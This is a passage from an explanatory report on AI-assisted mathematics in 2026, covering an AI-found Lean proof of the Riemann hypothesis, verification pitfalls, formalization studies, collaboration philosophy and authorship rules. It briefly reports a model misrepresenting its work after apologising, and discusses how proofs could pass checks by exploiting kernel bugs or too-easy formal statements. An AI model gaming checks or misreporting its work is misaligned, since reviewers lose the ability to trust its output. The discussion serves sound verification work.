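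OpenAI describes the result and the companion paper as an early glimpse of "a new kind of collaboration" between AI and mathematicians. The mathematicians did collaborate with each other. For example, Wang's suggestion simplified the proof, and Bloom proposed two of the questions Sawin discusses in his paper. But building on someone's proof is not enough to make that person a collaborator. Several teams wrote detailed accounts of Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and the members of each team did valuable work together, but this did not make Perelman their coauthor.

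The nine mathematicians also differed in how they described the model. Shankar wrote that the proof shows that current models are more than helpers, because they can have original ideas and carry them out. When Gizmodo asked Sawin whether AI was a partner or a search tool, he answered, "Currently, I'd say tool." These views are compatible, since a mathematician can use a model's original idea without collaborating with it.

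Explaining a proof can also lead to a new exchange with a model. In July, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied similar number fields to another problem in geometry and credited the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro. After the October release, Tao sketched one of the arguments about the zeta function and then invited others to explore it with AI. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) presents this as a way to use AI to enhance human understanding rather than replace it.

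## The Riemann hypothesis and proofs checked by computer

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is probably more than people have ever written by hand, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Nobody could read the proof from start to finish, as the nine mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof had done with that one. Other mathematicians confirmed within about a day that it was correct, but understanding it is taking much longer.

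### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but complex calculus gives exactly one way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, including one near 1/2 + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has real part exactly 1/2 (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026).

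The zeros control how regularly the primes occur. Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in ln x is prime. Adding up this density gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at one million can't exceed about 550, and that the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. A zero off the line would eventually cause much larger errors.

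Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. One of them, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, describes how the primes split between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave a remainder of 3.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Most of what outsiders know about the division of work comes from Alpöge. He had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He writes that he thought of combining two arguments that worked together in a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the zeta function. Claude then went well beyond him, as the proof turned out to need the theory of automorphic forms on larger groups, which he says he has not mastered.

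Alpöge's note includes a rough timeline, compiled by Claude, that starts on October 6. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. The timeline is therefore weak evidence about the details. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude. The timeline does show a longer exchange than most of OpenAI's October results involved. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts.

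Alpöge did not publish the written version because he considered it unreadable. He first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he admitted this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

The release was premature by Tao's rule of thumb about expert-level talks. Alpöge acknowledges that he published the proof before mastering the mathematics around it and intends to write it up properly. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects the proof to take some time to digest but sees one advantage in having a human author to talk to.

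### The strategy, as far as people understand it

The proof adapts a method that worked for a simpler version of the problem. In a finite number system with p elements, where p is prime, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has about p solutions. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for this equation is that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7 there are 11 solutions, so the difference is 4, which is within the limit of about 5.3.

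Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove such limits. He constructed a polynomial that is zero several times at every solution, in the sense that (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with these repetitions. So if Stepanov's polynomial has degree d and is zero m times at each of N solutions, N is at most d/m. Increasing m improves the bound, provided d does not grow too quickly.

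Differentiating a polynomial can detect its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no comparable derivative. Alpöge writes that the new proof gets around this with *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. In a chain of lifts, each lift serves as an additional repetition. For a sum over the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which would mean 1,000 lifts when X is one million. Alpöge considers this suggestion the most likely to astonish other mathematicians.

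The full argument needs far more than this. Tao reports that, on a very early analysis, it appears to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with symmetry. He lists it as the least understood so far of three results that Alpöge announced that day. The other two, both joint work, concern the equations of fluid flow and come with papers that people can read.

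Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began a readable account at once. By November 22 he had a 265-page working draft, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which he links to in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The draft covers only the zeta function. Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which he proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which gives an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright. The draft explains how the last part of the argument works, but not yet why the main inequality is true.

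On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. The 76,000-line version would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page, but it shows that most of the original length had little to do with the difficulty of the theorem.

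Other number theorists are explaining the proof too. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk covered in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians could accept the proof before they understood it because Lean requires every step to be justified, however obvious. A file that applies a lemma about even numbers to a number n, for example, must also contain a proof that n is even. An AI system can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished steps.

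Every proof also relies on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. An author can also write *sorry* in place of a missing proof, which is useful for unfinished work. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends a command that exposes both by listing every axiom behind a theorem. Three axioms are standard in Lean, and any other needs an explanation. A *sorry* anywhere in the supporting files appears in the list under its own name.

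Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask about AI-generated Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the answers for this proof:

| Question | How people answered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library | It matches |
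| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version | Exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers processed an exported copy | All accepted it |

Code on this scale can be hard to compile. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, and his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, which it did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

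Andrew Sutherland had finished most of the checks on the Riemann proof by the evening of its release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms, and that the independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. When Rubinstein ran nanoda, it checked the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the results depend on.

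A long proof in ordinary prose takes much more effort to check. On the same day, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that one expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument.

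The kernel is a program too, so it can contain bugs. Lean's creator writes that AI agents are very good at finding them, and he published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026 (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A false proof could in principle exploit such a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner calls this concern theoretical, because he has not seen an AI agent try it without an explicit request.

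Breitner responded to the problem with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. This assurance is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the correctness proof, and Claude also helped write the Riemann proof that con-leche later accepted. But a false proof would also have had to get past nanoda and several other separately written programs, which is very unlikely.

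### How a formal statement can miss its target

No program can check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. Buzzard's example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. He gives a short Lean version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of it, but still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

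A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might instead write that for every such n there are numbers p and q such that, *if* both are prime, then p + q = n. This can be proved by choosing p = 0, because 0 is not prime, so the condition fails and the "if" statement counts as true. The kernel would accept the proof, and the list of axioms would look normal, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

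For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small, because Mathlib's statement is short. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there and the statement excludes that case.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new, so they needed a fresh reading. *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause analysis by Artificial Wasteland, finds that two of them depend on a strict inequality that excludes zeros with real part 0. One of the functions is ζ(s)(1 − 3⁻ˢ), which is zero at s = 0 because 3⁰ = 1. That zero is not on the line with real part 1/2, so the statement would have been false if Alpöge had written "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0".

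A valid proof rules out a formal statement that is accidentally false, but not one that is accidentally too easy, as in the Goldbach example. The second mistake is a particular concern for theorems with long definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard's post on Xena says he has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of one family, the sporadic groups. He regards the proof's existence as by far the best evidence that the statement is right, but it is weaker evidence that the statement isn't too easy than that it isn't false.

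Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

A written proof and a Lean proof may use different arguments even when they state the same theorem. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compare OpenAI's written and Lean proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the two don't correspond, so the Lean check doesn't establish that the written argument is sound. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written argument, but anyone who now writes one will face it.

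### Erdős Problem 728

The Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728, from early 2026, is a smaller example of how this translation can work. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes how Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proof together, and Nat Sothanaphan wrote the readable version.

The problem is about when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. It does for a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10, because 10! × 2! is 12 times 5! × 7!. Here a + b exceeds n by 2. The theorem is that this excess can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

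The theorem also requires a and b to be smaller than n by a fixed proportion. Without that condition, one could choose b = n, making both products a! × n!, so the first would always divide the second. A Lean proof of this easier version would pass the kernel's checks but be worthless.

Sothanaphan's version shows the idea behind the proof. With n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k, the question is whether C(m + k, k), the number of ways to choose k things from m + k, divides C(2m, m). Kummer proved that a prime p divides C(2m, m) once for each carry when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the base 2 sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof finds values of m that produce many carries for all the small primes at once.

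Lean had verified only the code, so Sothanaphan had to check the prose. One person could do that for this proof, but even the compact version of the Riemann proof is probably too much for one person to translate and check without a lot of help.

### How people divide the work of formalization

In both of these cases AI produced a formal proof, and people explained it afterwards. Many Lean users instead start with a written proof and want to formalize it. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of that work these users want to hand over to AI and what they do in practice.

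The team surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about their preferences, about 70% wanted AI to automate core parts of formalization, but only about 41% mentioned using it to discover proofs. Two-thirds wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and another 15% never wanted to use AI. The most common complaint was unreliability, though many who complained used the tools anyway.

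In a separate experiment, seven participants received six problems with written proofs, ranging from simple number theory to topology, and tried to formalize them in Lean. Each participant did three problems without tools and three with any tools they liked. An answer counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right. Access to tools raised the chance of a correct answer by an estimated 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no clear effect on the time people took, and there was one problem that nobody solved, even with AI.

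Five of the seven participants did most of the formalization themselves and used AI for autocompletion or to look up lemmas. Another stayed closely involved while using one tool to suggest lemmas, a second to fill in routine code and a third to rewrite a passage in a different style. The last left most of the work to AI and solved only one of six problems. That person had little experience with Lean or mathematics, so the poor result may have been due more to inexperience than to delegation.

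The sample was small, and most participants were postgraduates or postdoctoral researchers. The instructions may also have encouraged some people to use AI when they otherwise wouldn't have. More importantly, Collins and colleagues did the study before coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became popular, so participants had to pass work between tools by hand.

By November 2026, the mathematician Mitchell Taylor was using AI to verify his own research papers in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. Mathematicians who follow them can hand over much more of the proof than most of the study's participants did, but they still need to read the formal statement themselves.

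## Whether such exchanges are collaboration: the arguments

The people in the formalization study differed mainly in how much work they delegated to AI. But someone can delegate a great deal without working *with* anyone, so the amount doesn't settle whether an exchange is collaboration. Philosophers of action have tried to say what makes an activity collaborative.

### What makes an activity joint

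The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people in a park who all run to the same shelter when a sudden rainstorm begins. If they are picnickers, each is just getting out of the rain, but dancers performing a piece set in the park are doing something together, even if their movements are exactly the same. Searle concludes that the difference lies in what they intend.

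Michael Bratman of Stanford has worked out in detail how the intentions have to fit together. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the three features of Bratman's 1992 account: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives a more exact version, using two people who plan a trip to Boston:

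1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

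Mutual support follows from these conditions. If one traveler intends that both get to Boston and knows that the other needs help with the luggage, not helping would be irrational.

Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient for joint activity but leaves open whether they are necessary, so an exchange that fails some of them might still be a joint activity.

### Applying the conditions to Lackenby's exchange

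Lackenby's work with the AI co-mathematician is a good test because each corrected the other. These corrections clearly show responsiveness, and also something like mutual support, since each side helped with problems in the other's work. It is harder to tell whether the system was *committed* to supporting him. Commitment shows mainly when helping a partner conflicts with something else, and neither account of the exchange describes such a conflict.

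Whether the system shared an intention with Lackenby depends on what an intention is. Bratman identifies intentions by their effects. An intention to visit Boston raises further problems, such as how to get a ticket, and rules out a flight to Paris on the same day. It also persists unless new information gives a reason to reconsider. One can look for these effects in a model's work without deciding whether the model has a mind. The AI co-mathematician showed some of them when it confirmed the meaning of the problem, divided the work and gave each part to a group of agents. Other systems have been less steady: Stappers, for example, had to keep reminding Claude about its log.

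The second and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet. The agents would presumably have worked on Barnea's question in the same way even if Lackenby had not cared about the answer, and OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without a partner. A mathematician can lose interest and close a session at any time, but a chatbot will normally keep answering as long as messages arrive. Neither party's intention depends on the other's in the way Bratman describes.

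The fifth condition is only partly met. Lackenby could read the reviewer's objection, which was what he needed. But Tao observes in his August essay that current AI tools are quite opaque about how they solve problems, especially when a company keeps their inner workings secret.

The mathematician's attitude alone can't make the exchange a collaboration. On Searle's account, someone can intend that "we" push a stalled car even if the other person is only stretching before a run. Similarly, a mathematician can sincerely write "we" about a session with a model that has no intentions.

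### Levels of involvement

Another approach ranks systems by what they do and leaves intentions aside. Jennifer Haase and Sebastian Pokutta distinguish four levels by how much of the creative work the AI does. A *digital pen* helps a person record and present ideas. A *task specialist* does one well-defined job, and an *assistant* gives broader support in a back-and-forth exchange. A *co-creator* contributes ideas of its own that shape the result. Typesetting Pixton's diagrams is close to the first level, and ChatGPT's replacement for Rajagopal's geometric series belongs to the last.

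Pokutta later worked with Zimmer and colleagues on a related scheme for mathematics and machine learning, which has five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1. Consultant | Answers specific questions | Asks, and judges the answers |
| 2. Typist | Writes text or code but doesn't run it | Makes all design decisions |
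| 3. Collaborator | Carries out a task, runs code and corrects its own work | Reviews each result and assigns the next task |
| 4. Research associate | Follows a research plan for hours or days | Steers and audits |

The word "collaborator" is used in a weak sense here. An agent at level 3 never sets the direction of the research, so Bratman might call much of this work delegation. A higher level also doesn't necessarily mean more collaboration. OpenAI's October release, for example, involved a great deal of autonomy but left almost nothing for anyone to respond to.

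### Ideas, objections and adaptation

The case for calling models collaborators rests mostly on their contributions. ChatGPT's construction made the polynomial bound for sumsets possible, and Claude suggested the two-selection rule that Voss needed. Other mathematicians can also build on such ideas. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University recalls that about a week after a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, people used ideas from its proof to refute a conjecture about sums and products. He hopes for a "golden age" in which mathematicians learn a lot of new mathematics this way.

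But building on an idea doesn't make its author a collaborator, as with Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A session adds the chance to object and be answered. Lackenby's reviewer objected for a correct reason, Bui-Thanh's assistant recovered after he explained its mistakes, and ChatGPT worked with Tao's half-formed questions.

Tao's statements in 2026 are favorable but careful. In March, OpenAI reported that he used ChatGPT for images and code in his research and considered AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. In April, he told Quanta Magazine, "Together we can bore a tunnel," but added that the work involves a lot of trying things to see what works. His August essay leaves open the question of who, or what, mathematicians will regard as having done the work.

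Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Tao both use AI in their research. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend treating AI for now as a tool or "junior partner", and they expect its role to develop "from convenient tool to assisting partner to ready collaborator".

They advise dividing the work between a blue team, which generates new material, and a red team, which tests it. They consider AI relatively safe as a reviewer, but safe as a generator only as long as the red team, which may be people or software such as Lean, can check its output. Lackenby's exchange fits this advice well. AI agents proposed the proof and found the flaw, and Lackenby then had to do both jobs himself, since he had to judge the objection and answer it. The Riemann proof fits too, but its red team was mostly software, so a project can follow the advice without much exchange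 between a person and a model.

Klowden and Tao also reject the idea that human thought has some special quality that AI can never share. Astronomers gave up the belief that the Earth is the center of the universe, yet people still care more about the Earth than about other planets. Klowden and Tao suggest thinking about intelligence in a similar way, with human and artificial minds in the same category but different in many ways. If they are right, nothing rules out collaboration with a model in principle, and one has to look at how particular models behave.

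One test Klowden and Tao mention is whether a system can coherently explain and defend the process that led to its work. OpenAI's unit distance proof did badly on this test because its readers could not work out why the model had taken a more complicated route than it needed. Klowden and Tao also wrote in March that deep conjectures were out of reach for fully autonomous AI, but the same proof showed this to be wrong two months later. They had warned that new developments might make anything they said out of date.

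### Whether a model learns from correction

In the October 2024 interview reproduced by the UCLA Faculty Association, Tao said that one reason not to treat a model like a graduate student is that students learn. When he told OpenAI's o1 that its approach didn't work, it apologized and changed course, but such models sometimes went back to what they had tried before, and a new session started from nothing. Tao said he was much more patient with students because even one who fails completely can improve.

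Tao also complained that o1 never found the cleverest steps, but later models have found such steps in several of the problems described above. He imagined a future in which people would do research by talking to a chatbot, and by July 2026 he was discussing a newly refuted conjecture with one.

Memory has improved mainly because of the software around the models. Zimmer and colleagues note that a chatbot starts each session with no information from earlier ones unless the user supplies it. But their agents read a file of instructions at the start of every session and keep a running report and a to-do list, so a correction written into these files is available in later sessions. This is more like giving a new colleague good notes than training a student, because the model itself doesn't change.

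The evidence on whether models slip back after a correction is mixed and anecdotal. Lackenby's repair remained in the final proof, and Lipshitz found that recent models hold their position on factual points. But Kolda saw a model apologize for misrepresenting its work and then do it again, and in Padhi's sessions Claude kept returning to the same ideas until it recorded failed approaches in a list. Nobody in these accounts measured how often a correction lasts.

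The best reply to Tao's objection is that collaboration doesn't require a partner to improve. A specialist who spends an afternoon on a colleague's problem, contributes a key lemma and then forgets it has still helped to solve the problem, as long as someone else remembers the lemma. But the objection is much stronger as a reason to work with students, because correcting a student helps to train a mathematician, while correcting a model may help only with the current project.

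### Framing, stakes and responsibility

Models also depend on people to frame the problem. Nathanson asked the questions about sumsets, Barnea asked the one about finite groups, and Voss chose the lemma. This doesn't rule out collaboration, since many human coauthors join a project after someone else has chosen the question. Models also sometimes change the question, as the AI co-mathematician did when it corrected Bérczi's conjecture. Still, a partnership is unequal if one partner always chooses the subject and decides when the work is finished.

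Another objection is that a model has nothing at stake. Ravi Vakil, on the same panel as Kontorovich, said that a model's first correct answer is exciting because it is a milestone, while a student's is exciting because the student has learned how to think. A mathematician may also care about a problem for years, as Alpöge did about the Riemann hypothesis, whereas a model shows no sign of minding when a session ends in failure.

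The reply is that partners can have very different reasons for working together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's motives unacceptable. This reply works only if the model has some reason of its own. The company behind a model has reasons, such as publicity, but those reasons make the company, not the model, a possible partner. The encyclopedia adds that a joint activity may not count as shared if one participant's motives are too manipulative, so a company's interest in the results could count against collaboration.

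Responsibility is a more serious difficulty. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together are committed to each other. As Bratman (2008) explains her view, each is entitled to hold the other accountable for doing their part. A mathematician can tell a model that its lemma is wrong, but can't hold it to a promise or damage its reputation. When OpenAI's sixth First Proof solution turned out to be wrong, the company withdrew its endorsement, and nobody expected the model to do anything. Klowden and Tao point out that the party responsible for an error may not be the one who gets credit for an insight.

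Bratman replies to Gilbert by imagining musicians who have read Ayn Rand's defenses of self-interest and insist that they owe each other nothing. He argues that they can still play a string quartet together, because their intentions and skill coordinate their playing. If he is right, a model's inability to take on obligations doesn't by itself prevent joint work.

A gap in a proof may go unnoticed for years, so coauthors rely on each other to answer for what they wrote. This is why responsibility matters so much in rules about authorship. A mathematician who checks everything a language model produces doesn't need this kind of trust. The less the mathematician checks, the more it matters that nobody else can answer for the unchecked parts.

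In Gowers's thought experiment, all the main ideas come from the model, so one could also doubt whether the *mathematician* contributed enough to call the result joint.

### If solving problems is only a proxy

The arguments so far assume that the shared goal is to prove something. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a September 2026 declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, disputes this. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which a community would then simplify and teach. If AI companies mass-produce solutions, a solution may no longer be a reliable sign of insight, and mathematicians may stop passing ideas to one another.

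Tao had given the reasoning in his August essay. The goals of mathematics include solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so measuring only one did little harm. But under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, partly because it is good at producing things that look satisfactory and partly because companies profit from achievements that are easy to advertise.

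The declaration bears on Bratman's first condition, though it doesn't mention him. Two travelers on the plane to Boston are not on a joint trip if one wants only air miles and would be just as happy to land elsewhere. A company that wants a solved problem and a mathematician who wants to understand it may likewise have different goals, even while they work on the same proof. This applies much less to Tao's own conversation with ChatGPT, which he used from start to finish to understand a known result. The medalists themselves write that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study.

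Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, goes further in his own practice. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he compares mathematical ideas to children who need years of care, and because he doesn't want AI to educate his children, he thinks about his ideas without it. He also says mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. On this view, a model would be the wrong kind of partner even if it were perfectly responsive.

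Two mathematicians who were unconvinced by the declaration replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the purpose, but objects that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding is always selective. He reasons that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so they can build on a machine's verified proofs too. He compares this to using GPS, which gives people their position without requiring any skill in navigation.

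Nguyen's comparison to GPS is a good defense of using such proofs, but it doesn't help the case for collaboration, because people who rely on GPS think of it as an instrument rather than a collaborator.

Tao published a more philosophical argument on his blog the day after the declaration. In *After Math* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede respond to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model showed that the equations can develop a singularity. De Toffoli and Duede call this an answer but not yet a solution.

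They distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An *intelligible* proof lets people see what makes the statement true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. The reverse also happens, when someone has a great insight but leaves out so much of the proof that others can't build on it. They argue that a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible.

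If they are right, the people who explain a model's proof do part of the solving, so Sawin, Wang and the others who reworked the unit distance proof would share in the solution. But the model never responded to them, so they and the model were more like Searle's picnickers, who reach the same shelter separately, than like his dancers.

De Toffoli and Duede add that mathematics would not be over even if AI also produced intelligible proofs, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and educate each other. An AI could therefore be a partner in proofs and still take no part in most of the subject. On the panel with Vakil and Kontorovich, Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study said he thinks of his work as telling a story, with proofs as part of its grammar. He sees no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting, but he expects that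 using machines will change what mathematicians value.

### Reproving Euclid

A model might be useful even if it is not a colleague, because it works differently from one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it was allowed to use. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

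The team then compared which earlier results each proof cited, using Thomas Heath's English edition as the human version. They measured similarity as the number of results both proofs cite, divided by the number cited in either. If one proof cites A, B, C and D and another cites C, D and E, they share two out of five, a similarity of 0.4. The three Opus runs averaged about 0.68 with each other, but only about 0.37 with the human proofs. The 0.68 figure compares a model with itself, but Li and colleagues report the same overall pattern across the three models.

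About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human ones. Where Euclid would cite an established theorem, the models often rebuilt the argument from more basic facts. Part of the gap arises because the models had to list everything they used, whereas the *Elements* leaves many definitions uncited. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models also cited earlier theorems than Euclid did.

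The similarity scores make the proofs look more different than they are. An AI judge, whose verdicts human experts partly checked, sorted the proofs by their arguments. In the Opus runs, about 27% used a different argument from Euclid's, and most of the rest used the same argument in finer or coarser steps. The share using a different argument was 7% for Fable and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. The experiment included only one human version of each proof, so it doesn't show how much two human geometers would have differed. The models had very probably seen Euclid's proofs in training, and they might behave differently on new theorems.

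A partner with different habits is useful to someone who wants a second opinion. The Opus proofs differed from Euclid's most often on the propositions with the longest human proofs, where 69% took a different route. Those are also the propositions where another route is most likely to be useful. In research, the unit distance proof showed how much it can help to pursue an approach that experts had dismissed.

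The similarity among the AI proofs limits this advantage. Asking the same model again will probably produce much the same proof, so three runs are less useful than three independent opinions. Asking a different model may help more, since Astra departed from Euclid's approach much more often than Fable did.

The mathematician's purpose in seeking a proof also matters. If an earlier theorem is in doubt, a proof that avoids it and starts from more basic facts is a valuable check. But a reader who wants to know why a proposition is true may learn more from Euclid, who cites the theorem that the result mainly depends on.

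## Authorship, credit and disclosure

Editors have to decide whose names go on a paper, even if philosophers leave open whether a model is ever a partner. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI tools as authors because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *Authorship in the AI Age*). AI tools also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a license agreement.

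The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a major computer science publisher, has more detailed criteria, which Michael Harris of Columbia University quotes in *Quick clarification on authorship* (Harris, 2026). An author must be an identifiable human being, have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and take full responsibility for everything in the paper.

These rules exclude a model however much it contributed, and they can also exclude the person who used it. If a model found and wrote the whole proof, someone who only typed the prompt may not have contributed enough to be an author, and then the paper has no author. Fortnow imagines a related case where he writes a paper by email with a student and discovers that the student has mostly been pasting his emails into ChatGPT and returning its answers. He would remove the student's name, but he would find it strange to publish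 the paper as his work alone.

One reader of Harris's post argued that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that blaming a program is pointless because it makes no difference to the program. Another reader agreed that an AI can't be the only author, but thought the ACM should allow it as a coauthor, since the human authors already answer for the whole paper. Listing the AI would make author lists more informative, but a statement disclosing its use can provide the same information without changing what it means to be an author.

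Some rules on AI-written text have loosened. FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness and accountability in computing, did not let authors use language models to generate text for its 2026 meeting. According to Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, the conference allows this for 2027 if authors disclose it, but an AI system still can't be an author.

### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

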